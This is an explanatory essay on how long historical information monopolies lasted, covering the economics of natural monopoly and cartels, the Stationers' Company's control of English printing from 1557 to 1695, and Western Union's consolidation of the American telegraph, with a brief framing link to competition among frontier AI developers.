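# How long past information monopolies lasted, and what that implies for control of frontier AI

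## What an information monopoly is and how to measure its duration

In an information monopoly, one organisation or cartel controls most of a society's means of copying, sending or gathering information. A cartel is a group of separate firms that agree to divide markets or fix terms instead of competing. In the sixteenth century a London guild gained control of English printing. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries companies, governments and cartels took control of telegraphs, telephones and the supply of news to newspapers. These monopolies lasted from a few decades to more than a century.

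How long such control lasts and what ends it have become practical questions again because a few companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Legal scholars and economists disagree over whether that market tends towards monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that it does not. Both sides reason from older industries such as the railways.

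Seven historical cases supply most of the evidence:

- English printing under the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, 1557–1695
- The American telegraph under Western Union, from 1866
- Britain's telegraphs, and later its telephones, under state ownership, chiefly through the Post Office, 1870–1984
- Submarine telegraph cables under British companies, 1870–1929
- The American telephone under Alexander Graham Bell's patents, and the competition that followed, 1876–1907
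- The American telephone under the Bell System, a group of companies with American Telephone and Telegraph at its head, 1907–1984
- News supply under a cartel of European agencies and, in the United States, the Associated Press, 1870–1945

The dates give the earliest start and latest end of each episode, and a controller may have held most of its market for only part of that time. Bell's patents, for example, expired in the 1890s, well before 1907.

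### Where control comes from

Control in these cases rested on legal exclusivity, cost structure, network effects, or agreements among rivals or with a supplier, and usually on more than one at a time.

The plainest kind of monopoly is legal exclusivity, in which a state forbids everyone but a chosen holder to do something. A charter can reserve a trade to a guild, and a patent reserves an invention to its owner for a fixed term. The usual defence of patents is that a limited monopoly encourages investment in invention, but firms can also use them to restrict competition. *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux 2019) recounts the economist Walton Hamilton's 1941 argument that large American companies were using patents as barriers to entry and licensing agreements to divide up markets. Legal exclusivity also depends on politics, since a legislature can revoke what it grants. Faccio and McConnell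 found that political connections greatly help large firms stay large where regulation already restricts entry.

Cost structure can keep rivals out with no law at all. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Goldstein and Salib, following the economist William Baumol, give the exact condition. Let C(Q) be the cost to one firm of making a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, for every way of splitting Q into two parts Q1 and Q2,

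C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Economists call a cost function subadditive when one firm can produce a given output for less than two or more firms could by dividing it among them. Suppose a firm must spend 100 on plant before it makes anything, and then 1 on each unit. One firm can make 100 units for 200, an average of 2 per unit. Two firms making the same 100 units spend 300, an average of 3 per unit, however they divide the output, because each must buy its own plant.

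The same arithmetic explains why a second firm stays away. If two firms build plants and compete on price, each will undercut the other until the price nears 1, the cost of an extra unit, and neither will recover the 100 it spent on its plant. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and nobody has much reason to build one.

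Natural monopoly depends on the size of the market and the production technique, so it can end. Suppose demand in the example grows from 100 units to 10,000. One firm would then spend 10,100, and two firms would spend 10,200. One firm is still cheaper, but the second plant adds only about 1 percent to the total cost, and customers might gladly pay that for a choice of supplier. Or suppose one plant can make no more than 50 units. A market of 100 units then needs two plants whoever owns them, so having a single firm no longer saves money.

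A network effect is the gain in a service's value to each user as more people use it. A telephone subscriber on a network of 1,000 people can call 999 others, while a subscriber on a network of 100 can call 99. Newcomers therefore tend to join the larger network even at a somewhat higher price, which makes it larger. Interconnection, the linking of rival networks so that customers of one can reach customers of the other, removes most of this advantage, so the larger network has a reason to refuse it. Network effects also protect a leading service less than they seem to. Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all exist despite Facebook's enormous user base, because people can easily join another service. They also cite MySpace, an earlier social network that collapsed soon after Facebook entered its market. Once enough users have left a service, the network effect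 works against it and the remaining users leave faster.

Firms can also win control by agreement, but a cartel left to itself tends to break down. Each member gains by quietly undercutting the agreed price, and outsiders gain by undercutting it too. John D. Rockefeller, the president of Standard Oil, called such agreements "ropes of sand" after one among American oil refiners collapsed in 1872. An arrangement with a supplier served him better. Every refiner needed railways to move its oil, and only a few railways served the oil region. This made rail transport a bottleneck input, which is something every competitor needs and only a few suppliers can provide.

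By Lamoreaux's account, the railways planned to give a chosen group of refiners a discount on their own shipments and a further payment on their competitors' shipments. Violent opposition from oil producers stopped the plan before it took effect. But for several months it looked as if it would go ahead, and Rockefeller used that time to persuade the other Cleveland refiners to sell out, many at prices they thought too low. Standard was soon large enough to demand discounts from the railways on its own. Its share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent during the 1870s.

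Costs do not seem to explain that rise. Lamoreaux, drawing on the economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, notes that a refinery could reach its lowest costs well below Standard's capacity, so the market was not a natural monopoly. The business historian Alfred Chandler credited Standard with economies of scale, but most of the advances he described came after the 1870s, when the company was already dominant.

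Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, prohibits monopolising markets and restraining trade. It can change the form that an agreement takes. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, dates from 1890. *Factories of Ideas?* (Creanza, 2025) describes how court rulings from 1895 onwards made clear that the act prohibited cartels but left mergers legal. Firms that wanted to restrict output and keep prices high then had to merge, and a great many did.

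### Counting the years of control

Duration of control is the number of years from when a controller first holds more than half of its market to when it no longer does. A cartel's share is its members' combined share, and its duration is counted for as long as they keep to the agreement.

The rule is awkward to apply because much depends on how one defines the market. A company that carries 90 percent of a country's telegrams has a smaller share of its long-distance messages once people can telephone, and it may lose control of long-distance messaging decades before it loses control of telegrams. Nobody compiled annual market shares in the sixteenth century, so for older cases the dates of charters and statutes have to be used instead. Those dates can overstate or understate how long a monopoly lasted, since illegal presses may have taken business from a guild with a perfect legal title,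 and a firm may keep its customers long after its title has gone.

A monopoly can outlast its original legal form, as Standard Oil's did. In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the Standard Oil Company to withdraw from the trust that held its acquisitions together. Standard dissolved the trust, moved its legal home to New Jersey, and reorganised there as a holding company, a firm whose business is to own the shares of others. Measured by control of the market rather than by the life of the trust, the monopoly lasted more than thirty years, until the United States Supreme Court broke the company up in 1911.

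A firm's lifespan also differs from the duration of its monopoly. Companies descended from Standard Oil, including ExxonMobil, still sell oil, and Western Union still sends money abroad for its customers, although it no longer sends telegrams. A company can survive as long as it finds something to sell, but it has a monopoly only while customers have almost no alternatives, so it can lose the monopoly and still prosper.

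### How control ends

Control can end when a substitute technology does the monopolist's job without needing the monopolist's assets. The telephone was such a substitute for the telegraph. The monopolist may keep its whole network and all its legal rights and still lose the market, because customers no longer need what it owns.

Antitrust works through the courts, and American courts have traditionally judged companies by their conduct. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, it held that size alone did not violate the Sherman Act. The government had to show that the company had set out to exclude others from the trade, and the evidence against Standard was abundant. Some cases end before a verdict in a consent decree, a court order on terms both sides accept. In 1920 the largest American meatpackers agreed to one that required them, among other things, to give up their interests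 in stockyards. Antitrust can also be slow. Standard dominated its industry by the end of the 1870s, but Congress did not pass the Sherman Act until 1890, and the break-up came 21 years after that.

The remaining kind of ending is state action, which does not require a finding of wrongdoing. A government can end or replace a monopoly by statute, by taking ownership, or by withdrawing a legal privilege. The expiry of a patent or a licensing law also counts, because the state set its term. State action can also start a monopoly, as it did in 1870 when the British government bought competing private telegraph companies and ran them as one.

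### How long dominance lasts in ordinary industry

Dominance in ordinary manufacturing more often ends gradually, as rivals enter, make the same product and take customers a few at a time. In the wave of American mergers around 1900, about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations. Lamoreaux estimates that roughly a third of these combinations started with more than 70 percent of their market and half with more than 40 percent. Few kept that position for long. When a combination raised its prices, new firms came in and its share fell. Lamoreaux adds in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* that most of the combinations were less efficient than the rivals that appeared almost at once.

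Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat (1984), in *The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929*, studied 42 firms that had once dominated their branch of American manufacturing. They tried to explain jointly how fast the firms' market shares declined and how much profit they earned, starting from the theory of dynamic limit pricing. In this theory, a dominant firm that charges a high price earns more now but makes it worthwhile for rivals to enter. A low enough price (the limit price) keeps rivals out but sacrifices the extra profit. Over a long horizon, the firm may earn the most by keeping its price fairly high and losing market share gradually.

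Caves and colleagues extended this theory with simulations and found that higher barriers to entry generally bring both higher profits and a slower loss of share. The records of the 42 firms agreed substantially with the theory, under which decline can be the profitable choice rather than a sign of failure. The sample is biased toward decline, however, because firms picked for having once been dominant have more room to fall than to rise. The result about barriers is more useful for information monopolies, whose barriers were often far higher than a manufacturer's.

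*Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) traces the founding dates of the largest American industrial companies (in manufacturing and mining) in 1917, 1955 and 2018. On all three lists the founding dates cluster between 1880 and 1920, so the median age rose from 30 in 1917 to 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018. But the companies on the lists changed considerably. Only 21 percent of the top industrial companies of 1955 were still on the 2018 list, and another 21 percent survived inside companies that had bought them. Of the 388 companies on the 2018 list, 137 dated from 1880–1920, but only 50 of those had been among the top 388 in 1955. Xerox and Harley-Davidson are among the old firms that reached the top late.

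To explain the pattern, Ma and colleagues built a model in which a technology that rewards large scale becomes cheap to adopt, and the firms that adopt it early improve with practice. In the model, these conditions are enough to keep one generation of firms on top for a century, while luck changes the ranking of firms within it. Retail and wholesale have no such dominant generation, and in the model their firms do not seem to improve with practice in the same way. German industry shows the same pattern as American industry, but British industry does not.

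The study measures size by sales or assets, and a company can be very large without controlling its market. Ma and colleagues also largely left out communications companies, because regulation can heavily shape that sector. Their finding is still relevant to whether early leaders in a new technology keep their place, although the cohort may last far longer than any one company in it.

*The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2009) tracked Japanese manufacturing industries from 1975 to 2004 and found that market leaders kept their position for 20 years on average. It is hard to say whether that is long. Sutton (2004) complains in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* that one school of economists would read 20 years as proof that leadership lasts and another as proof that it is fleeting, because neither has a benchmark.

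Sutton's benchmark is a random walk, in which the gap between leader and rival is as likely to widen as to narrow, whatever its size. Chance alone then produces surprisingly long reigns. Suppose a leader is five percentage points ahead and the gap moves up or down by one point a year with equal probability. The rival would need about 55 years to have an even chance of catching up. A long reign alone is therefore weak evidence that the leader has any special advantage. In the published version, Sutton (2007) tested the benchmark on 45 Japanese industries over 23 years and found that in at least some of them leaders lasted longer than chance would predict.

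A firm can lead a market with a quarter of the sales and still not control it, so 20 years is only a loose yardstick for a monopoly. The differences between industries are more informative. Kato and Honjo found that leadership tended to last longer in industries that needed a lot of capital and in those with legal cartels. It was less likely to last in industries with high research spending, volatile demand or large imports. Telegraphs, cables and telephones needed a great deal of capital, and the law protected several of their owners, so one would expect control there to outlast a typical manufacturer's lead. It is hard to estimate how much longer from seven cases, since people study them partly because they lasted.

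## The Stationers' Company and English printing, 1557–1695

The earliest known printing monopoly was granted for five years but lasted only a few months. In September 1469 the government of Venice gave Johannes of Speyer, a German master printer, the sole right to print in the city and its dominions. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*, explains that Venice often made such grants to immigrants who brought in a new craft, and that the councillors probably saw nothing special in this one. The grant lapsed after Johannes died. His brother carried on the business without it, and the government never again gave a printer such a broad right.

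At least 50 printers worked in Venice between 1469 and 1480, and the city eventually had roughly 200 presses, compared with 37 in Rome and 150 in Paris and Lyon together. Kostylo believes that printing in Venice would never have grown so fast had the monopoly run its full term. That is hard to prove, because the city's wealth and trade would have attracted printers anyway. But in 1470 about a dozen new printers opened shops in Rome and other Italian towns and only two in Venice, which suggests that even a short-lived monopoly deterred some printers.

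Open competition was hard on Venetian printers. An edition of 930 Bibles cost 450 to 500 ducats to produce, at a time when a typesetter earned 50 or 60 ducats a year. A rival edition could ruin the publisher. By 1473 people were complaining that Venice had too many books, and many presses failed after one or two titles. From the 1490s printers there applied for exclusive rights to single titles, and by 1526 they had obtained at least 254. In England one guild, the Stationers' Company, gained control of both printing and the rights to individual titles, and kept it for more than a century.

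### The charter of 1557

Before 1557 anyone in England, native or foreign, could print, according to *The Stationers' Company and Constraints on English Printing*. Grocers, drapers and barber-surgeons ran presses alongside the Stationers, a London guild of scribes, illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers that dated from 1403. The Stationers asked the Crown for a charter in 1542 but did not get one, probably because the other guilds opposed it. Queen Mary granted them a charter in 1557.

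Under the charter, only Company members and holders of letters patent, which were direct grants from the monarch, could print anything for sale in England or its dominions. According to Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech*, 97 stationers received the privilege. Later members gained it by serving an apprenticeship. The Company was not rich. Barnard, in the *Introduction* to a volume of *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain*, ranks it 56th of 63 London guilds in 1557.

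### How the Company kept control

The Company controlled its members through a register. A member who wanted to publish a book first obtained a licence from the wardens, the Company's senior officers, and then entered the title in the register. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (2008), this gave the member the sole right to print that title, with no time limit, and the member could sell or bequeath the right under the Company's rules. Authors could not hold this right because they were not members.

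Members had to take their disputes to the Company's own court before any other. Its penalties were often mild. In December 1557 it fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without a licence, and in later disputes it usually arbitrated. The arrangement was in effect a cartel that divided the market title by title and dealt with cheats itself. It did not cover every book, because the Company encouraged members to register titles but did not require it until 1637. The bibliographer W. W. Greg estimated that members properly registered between 60 and 70 percent of the books printed in London from 1576 to 1640.

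The charter allowed the Company's wardens to search for illegal printing throughout the country, and from 1586 they could seize the equipment as well as the books. They were to have an illegal press sawn in pieces or battered at a smith's forge, then return what remained to its owner, according to instructions quoted in Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008).

Financial interest also kept the members together, though disputes over money nearly split the Company first. The Crown had granted a few favoured people patents, which were exclusive rights to print whole classes of book. In 1577 no more than ten stationers controlled the most profitable classes, including Bibles, law books, almanacs and the ABC used to teach children to read. Printers without patents complained that the system would ruin them and estimated that it affected about 175 people in the trade. John Wolfe,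 their unofficial leader, printed protected titles anyway. He maintained that anyone could print any lawful book regardless of the Queen's commands, and in 1582 the authorities sent him to prison.

A commission of the Privy Council, the Queen's advisers, upheld the patents in 1583 but persuaded their holders to give up some titles for the benefit of the Company's poorer members. Wolfe admitted his error, and in return he joined the Company and received a share in the ABC patent, one of the patents he had attacked.

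The Company later formalized such sharing in the English Stock, a joint business that held patented titles and in which members owned shares. Harvey (2005), in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*, remarks that the Stock was meant to help poor printers but enriched the Company. By the end of the seventeenth century, the Stock owned many of the trade's safest products, short books in English that sold out and needed reprinting year after year. Shareholders lost money whenever somebody pirated one of these books, so they had good reason to report it.

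### The decrees of 1586 and 1637

The Company could fine its members, but it needed the state to punish everyone else. The Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges that sat without a jury, provided that help. Its decree of 1586 required printers to register every press with the Company and allowed them to set up presses only in London, Oxford and Cambridge. Nobody could use a press less than six months old until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London judged that deaths and retirements had sufficiently reduced the number of printing houses. Anyone who broke the Company's rules now had to answer to the Star Chamber.

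The Stationers had lobbied for this. In a petition of May 1586 they argued that the first printer of a book bears the cost of the author's work, while a copier gets the text free and can sell it for less. Copyright's defenders still make this argument, but it does not explain why the number of printers needed a limit. Christopher Barker, the Queen's Printer, had a simpler reason. He reported in 1582 that eight or ten printing houses would be enough for England and Scotland together, when London alone had 23. Too many printers would leave some presses idle, and firms with idle presses have a strong incentive to copy one another's best sellers.

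In 1637 the Star Chamber went much further. Its decree, preserved in full in Rushworth (*The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*), named the 20 master printers it would allow in addition to the King's printers and those of the universities. Each could keep two presses, or three after serving as Master or Upper Warden of the Company, so the limit for all 20 shops was between 40 and 60 presses. Each master also had to give a bond of £300 not to print unlicensed books. An unauthorised printer faced the pillory and a whipping through the streets of London.

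Several clauses dealt with supplies. Carpenters could not build presses, and smiths could not forge parts for them, without telling the wardens. Only four people in the country were allowed to cast type, which every printer needed. The court thus created a bottleneck by law in a trade that did not naturally have one. Nobody could import books in English, and importers had to land foreign books in London, where a clergyman and the wardens would be present when the bales were opened.

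### Did the Crown trade a monopoly for censorship?

Many historians have seen the charter as a bargain in which the Crown gave the Stationers a monopoly and they policed the press in return. The preamble supports this reading, since it presents the charter as a remedy for seditious and heretical books. The copyright historians Harry Ransom and Lyman Ray Patterson largely accepted the preamble's account.

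Deazley, relying heavily on work by the historian Cyndia Clegg, doubts that the charter was mainly meant for religious censorship. The Stationers had already asked a different monarch for a charter 15 years earlier. In 1558, a year after granting it, Mary had to issue another proclamation against heretical books, some of them secretly printed in England. Then in 1559 Elizabeth, a Protestant, confirmed the charter in almost the same words, including its praise of Catholic doctrine. She would hardly have done so if she had thought of the Company mainly as an instrument of religious censorship. The Company also did little censoring. Only about 50 of the roughly 1,600 entries in its register between 1557 and 1571 record the approval of a church or state official. When Elizabeth wanted to suppress a book, she usually issued a proclamation against it.

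On this evidence, the charter looks like an ordinary grant to a guild, and a bargain came later. The Stationers first offered themselves as guardians against heresy and treason in their petition of 1586, and the Star Chamber issued its decree seven weeks later. Clegg found official approval in 3 percent of register entries in the 1560s and 42 percent in the 1580s.

Even then the Stationers cared more about piracy than sedition. In 1663 Roger L'Estrange, soon to become the government's Surveyor of the Press, pointed out that illegal pamphlets had multiplied since 1660, but the authorities had prosecuted only one bookseller and fined none. That year the printers asked the King for a company separate from the booksellers, who now dominated the Stationers. They hinted that with a monopoly they would no longer need to print treason to make a living.

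### Secret and foreign presses

The Company never had complete control, but censorship failed more often than the monopoly did. Barnard calls press censorship in this period usually ineffective, and Harvey thinks Tudor and early Stuart attempts to regulate printing failed outright. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 of the items known to have been printed in 1668 and found the required licence in only 52. But a member of the Company could print an unlicensed book on a registered press, so such figures mostly measure evasion of the censors. Harvey still concludes that the same laws significantly affected the structure of the trade.

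Secret presses took some business. The decree of 1637 blamed much of the "secret Printing in Corners" on unemployed journeymen (qualified printers without their own shops) and required master printers to employ them. Company men also took part in the illegal trade. Barnard describes officials who confiscated books and then sold them for their own profit.

Foreign presses were probably the greater problem. Continental publishers had cheaper paper and a much larger market, so Dutch printers could undersell London printers on English Bibles, and foreign Latin schoolbooks were both cheaper and better. Clegg counted an average of 31 continental imprints a year in the five years before 1621, and 59 in 1621, when war in central Europe had created a demand for news. Stationers made an average of 147 entries a year in the register between 1576 and 1640, a figure that leaves out reprints and unregistered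 books. London therefore seems to have printed most books in English even in 1621, but it did not print most learned books. The philosopher John Locke owned some 3,500 books, and fewer than half came from British presses. By the more-than-half rule, the Company had a monopoly of English-language printing but never of Latin books.

### What happened when the state withdrew

The Company depended on courts it did not control. In July 1641 Parliament, in conflict with Charles I, abolished both the Star Chamber and the High Commission, the church court that had helped the Company regulate the press. *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (Deazley 2008) reports that journeymen then opened their own shops, printers pirated one another's titles, and members stopped using the register. By 1643 the Company was desperate enough to petition Parliament. It compared itself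 to an overstocked field whose cattle break out when the grass runs short.

Parliament also wanted to stop the flood of hostile pamphlets, and in June 1643 it restored licensing, registration and the right of search. In the preamble to its ordinance, it conceded that stationers and outsiders alike had set up private presses and were publishing so much that no amount of effort could catch them all. The poet John Milton attacked the new rules the following year in *Areopagitica*, which he published without a licence.

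These rules became void when the monarchy returned in 1660. Two years later Parliament passed the Licensing Act, which contemporaries usually called the Printing Act. Treadwell (2002), in *The stationers and the printing acts*, cites the judgement that Parliament took most of it from the decree of 1637. The decisive difference was that the decree had no expiry date, while the act was to run for only two years, so the monopoly would end unless Parliament kept voting to extend the act.

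That first happened in 1679. *Liberating the Press* (Kazan, 2023) explains that Parliament was preoccupied with the Popish Plot, an invented Catholic conspiracy to kill Charles II, and with attempts to bar his Catholic brother James from the throne. The Whigs, the party behind those attempts, needed the opposition press and let the act expire. By March 1681 there were 23 periodicals. Charles responded with proclamations, trials and a newspaper that supported him, and by August 1684 only four periodicals were left. He did this without a Licensing Act, which suggests that the Crown needed the Company much less than the Company needed the Crown. James revived the act in 1685, soon after he became king.

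| Years | Legal backing for the Company's control |
|---|---|
| 1557–1641 | Royal charter, with Star Chamber decrees |
| 1641–1643 | Charter alone |
| 1643–1660 | Ordinances and acts of Parliament |
| 1660–1662 | Charter and royal proclamations |
| 1662–1679 | Licensing Act |
| 1679–1685 | Charter alone |
| 1685–1695 | Licensing Act, revived |

The final lapse came 138 years after the charter. If a cartel's duration counts only while its members keep to the agreement, the three gaps reduce that by about ten years. However, the rules in force during the 1640s and 1650s probably worked less well than the table implies.

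### The end of the Licensing Act in 1695

Support for the act was weak when it came up for renewal in 1693. The government's licenser, Edmund Bohun, had just approved a pamphlet claiming that William III and Mary II ruled England by right of conquest. Both houses of Parliament condemned the pamphlet and asked the King to dismiss Bohun. Independent printers and booksellers argued that the restrictions had driven most of the trade to Holland, and that without them England would have work for twice as many printers. Some members of the House of Lords objected to the monopolies and, it seems, even more to searches of their own houses. The Commons still voted for renewal, by 99 to 80, but only for a year and then until the end of the next session.

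In the winter of 1694–95 Locke wrote a critique of the act to make the case against its next renewal. He wrote it for his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. More than half of it is about the Company's monopoly on ancient authors. Locke thought it absurd for anyone to own the works of writers who had died long before printing existed, and he complained that the monopoly made their books expensive and kept out better foreign editions. He also thought words such as "heretical" and "offensive" were so vague that they left everything to the licenser's judgment. He believed people should be free to print whatever they were free to say, and be held responsible afterwards if they broke the law.

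Bohun defended licensing by arguing that punishment after publication came too late, because a seditious paper would already have done its harm. The lawyer James Harrington, who also supported licensing, said that free imports would destroy the English trade. He added that English printers earned more than Dutch ones because the law limited their number, but the act's opponents were complaining about this higher pay for a few printers.

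Clarke introduced a replacement bill with no compulsory licensing, no register of titles and no ban on imports. The Lords preferred to renew the old act. On 18 April 1695 the Commons sent them a list of objections that owed much to Locke. The session ended on 3 May with neither measure passed, so the act expired. Few people expected the lapse to be permanent, but Parliament considered nine more bills on the press before 1710 and the Commons passed none.

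The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay thought that the Commons did not understand what they were doing, since their reasons were about details and never mentioned the principle of a free press. Kazan disagrees. Most of the arguments against licensing were decades old by 1695, and members could remember what had happened in 1679. Kazan argues that the economic and political setting had changed. After the Revolution of 1688, a court refused to uphold a trading company's monopoly that rested only on a royal grant. Parliament also did not want to leave the Crown a way to reward its friends without parliamentary consent. From 1694, the government was borrowing from the public through the new Bank of England, so investors wanted reliable news.

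The argument about monopolies is convincing, because the Commons attacked the Company's hold on the classics and questioned the Crown's right to grant patents in books. Public credit is not among the reasons Kazan reports, so that part of the case rests mostly on timing. The Crown may also have felt that it had another way to act against printers, because in 1693 it had used the law of treason to convict and execute one, William Anderton.

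The trade grew quickly after the act lapsed. London had 50 printing presses in 1695 and 150 ten years later. A printer was at work in Bristol within the month, and others set up in Shrewsbury in 1696 and Exeter in 1698. The official *London Gazette* had been the only newspaper, but by the end of 1695 it had three successful rivals. By 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week, and by the mid-1720s there were about two dozen provincial papers. This rapid entry shows that printing was not a natural monopoly, since new firms could cover their costs alongside the old ones. The law had been the main thing keeping them out.

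### What outlived the monopoly on presses

The owners of registered titles did not much mind the end of censorship, but they had also lost the law that protected their titles from piracy. Parliament replaced it in 1710 with the Statute of Anne (full title in Deazley 2008, *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710*), which gave the right to print a book to its author or to whoever had bought the right from the author. Protection lasted 14 years for a new book, plus 14 more if the author was still alive, and 21 years for a book already in print. Authors no longer needed a member of the Company to own the right for them.

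Leading London booksellers rejected the time limit. They argued that authors had always had a permanent right under the common law, which judges develop case by case, and had passed it on to the booksellers who bought their work. They said the statute merely added penalties for a few years. A court agreed with them in 1769. But Alexander Donaldson, an Edinburgh bookseller who specialised in cheap reprints, took the question to the House of Lords, which ruled in *Donaldson v Beckett* (1774) that copyright in a published book lasted only as long as the statute provided. The booksellers had kept up their claim to perpetual ownership for 79 years after the presses became free.

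The Company's almanac monopoly lasted a year longer. It began with a patent that two printers bought in 1571, and it became one of the Company's most dependable sources of income. Thomas Carnan, a London bookseller, began selling his own almanacs, and in 1775 the courts ruled that the Crown had never had the power to grant anyone exclusive rights to them. The Company tried to recover the market (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on Stationers' Company v. Carnan (1775)*), and a stamp duty later gave it a monopoly in practice again.

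## Western Union and the American telegraph from 1866

Western Union took control of the American telegraph mainly by buying its competitors, without a monopoly grant like the Stationers' royal charter. Only fifteen years earlier, dozens of companies had been competing for the business.

An electric telegraph sends pulses of current along a wire, and an operator at the far end turns them back into letters. In 1843, Congress gave Samuel Morse $30,000 to build an experimental line between Baltimore and Washington. Morse offered the government his patent for $100,000. Congress considered the offer for nearly two years and refused it, according to Western Union's *The Proposed Union of the Telegraph and Postal Systems* (1869). Morse's business manager then sold the rights piecemeal to regional companies.

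By 1851 there were 75 telegraph companies with 21,147 miles of wire, according to the economic historian Tomas Nonnenmacher. Four of them competed between New York and Buffalo, and rates there fell by more than half. Long-distance customers did worse, because a telegram from Boston to St Louis could pass over the lines of five firms, none of which took responsibility if it arrived garbled or not at all.

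### From 75 companies to one

Entrepreneurs had been able to build lines without a licence from Morse by using Royal House's machine, which printed letters, or Alexander Bain's, which marked chemically treated paper. In 1852, by Nonnenmacher's account, the courts found that Bain's telegraph infringed Morse's patent, and Bain companies merged with Morse companies across the country. Regional monopolies followed, most of which owned both the House and the Morse rights. In 1857 the six largest signed a pooling agreement called the "Treaty of Six Nations".

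Rockefeller's early agreements with other refiners collapsed, but this cartel's members bought one another, and by 1864 only Western Union and the American Telegraph Company were left. The United States Telegraph Company, which had combined smaller independent firms, was competing with both. Western Union absorbed its two rivals in 1866, which gave it more than 90 percent of the market.

Railways had helped Western Union reach that position. The historian Richard John, in *The New York Telegraph Act of 1848 and the Culture of Entrepreneurship*, credits Hiram Sibley, who led the company, with building close ties with railways to limit competition. Sibley also secured a federal grant to build a telegraph line across the continent.

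A telegraph company needed long, clear strips of land and people nearby to mend the wires. Railways had both, and they needed telegraphs to keep their trains from colliding. The Bureau of Labor's *Investigation of Western Union and Postal Telegraph-Cable Companies* (1909) reproduces Western Union's standard railway contract. Under it, Western Union supplied the poles and wire, and the railway supplied most of the labour. The railway granted Western Union the exclusive right of way for commercial telegraphs along its tracks, so far as the law allowed. It also agreed to carry a competitor's men and materials only at ordinary local rates and to unload them only at regular stations. The contract ran for 25 years and covered any line the railway later acquired.

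The railway's station operators also handled public telegrams, but only for Western Union. In Iowa, railways ran 1,057 of Western Union's 1,100 offices, and 482 of the 1,100 took in less than $5 a month. A rival could hardly have paid an operator out of that. The surviving form of contract dates from the 1900s, but Nonnenmacher found in *Law, emerging technology and market structure* (1996) that by 1868 telegraph companies had already signed exclusive contracts with railways and refused to connect competitors to their lines.

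### The Telegraph Act of 1866

Congress reacted quickly to the mergers. Senator John Sherman, who later gave his name to the antitrust act of 1890, wanted to help the National Telegraph Company, a new competitor whose board included his brother. According to Aaron Honsowetz, Sherman proposed to let this one company build lines along any post road (a road designated for carrying mail). After other senators objected to the favouritism, he extended the offer to every telegraph company that agreed to carry government telegrams at a discount and accepted a method for setting the price at which the government could buy it out.

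Members of Congress also discussed regulating rates and buying Western Union's lines. According to Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, one senator called such measures an "entering wedge" against the monopoly. The act that passed in July 1866 was much milder, but it let companies that accepted its terms ignore local monopolies, such as the 15-year exclusive right California had given one company to connect San Francisco with nearby cities. Honsowetz finds that rivals used the act to enter the market.

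The act still did not end Western Union's dominance, partly because Western Union could use it too. The company accepted the terms in June 1867 and later relied on the act in court to defeat a Florida company that held an exclusive state grant. The act also opened only public land and post roads, while the best routes were on railway land, where a newcomer could not put up poles without the railway's consent.

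This limit eventually hurt Western Union itself. It had paid the Pennsylvania Railroad $75,000 a year since 1881 to use its land. In 1902 the railway told it to remove its poles and signed a contract with a competitor. Western Union argued that railways were post roads, so the act entitled it to stay if it paid compensation. In *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Pennsylvania Railroad Company* (1904) the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument. Western Union's hold on the best routes had therefore always depended on whether the railways would renew its contracts.

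Honsowetz also argues that the act gave companies more reason to invest in technology, because they could no longer rely on local privileges. In 1872 Western Union bought a method of sending two messages at once over a single wire, and it later bid for Thomas Edison's method of sending four. The timing fits his argument, but any company with crowded wires would have wanted these inventions even without the act.

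### The campaign for a postal telegraph

Reformers wanted the Post Office to run its own telegraph or to buy Western Union, as Britain bought its private telegraph companies in 1870. They introduced more than 70 bills to do this between 1866 and 1890 (Hochfelder 2002, *Constructing an Industrial Divide*). *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* (Kovarik 2023) counts 96 bills and resolutions between 1870 and 1910 about Western Union and the Associated Press, the news agency that protected Western Union from criticism in newspapers. Western Union's lobbyists blocked almost all of them.

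Western Union argued publicly in its 1869 statement that private owners had taken up an invention the government had refused, and that a subsidised competitor would destroy their investment. It also claimed that the United States had one telegraph office for every 7,549 people, compared with one for every 60,249 in continental Europe, and that an average telegram cost 57 cents in the United States and nearly 82 cents in Europe.

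The price comparison is doubtful. It assumes that Western Union carried 10.1 million messages in the year to June 1867, but the National Bureau of Economic Research series *Number of Messages Sent, Western Union Telegraph Company for United States* gives 5.9 million for 1867. Dividing the same receipts by the smaller number gives about 98 cents a message, more than the European average. The two counts may cover different kinds of message, but the company had a reason to prefer the larger one, which made its average price look lower.

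Western Union's best defence was that prices were falling. Average rates fell from $1.09 a message in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900. A telegram from New York to San Francisco cost $7.45 in 1866 and $1 from 1884. The company still remained very profitable, with profit making up about a quarter of its receipts in both 1888 and 1898.

### Jay Gould's rival companies

Congress would not create a competitor to Western Union, but the financier Jay Gould built two. In 1874 he acquired a small company, the Atlantic and Pacific, and used his access to railway land to turn it into a serious rival. Western Union bought it out in late 1877, and Gould received a large block of Western Union shares. In May 1879 he started again with another small company, which he soon expanded and renamed the American Union. Early in 1881 he gained working control of Western Union, replacing William H. Vanderbilt as the leading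 shareholder.

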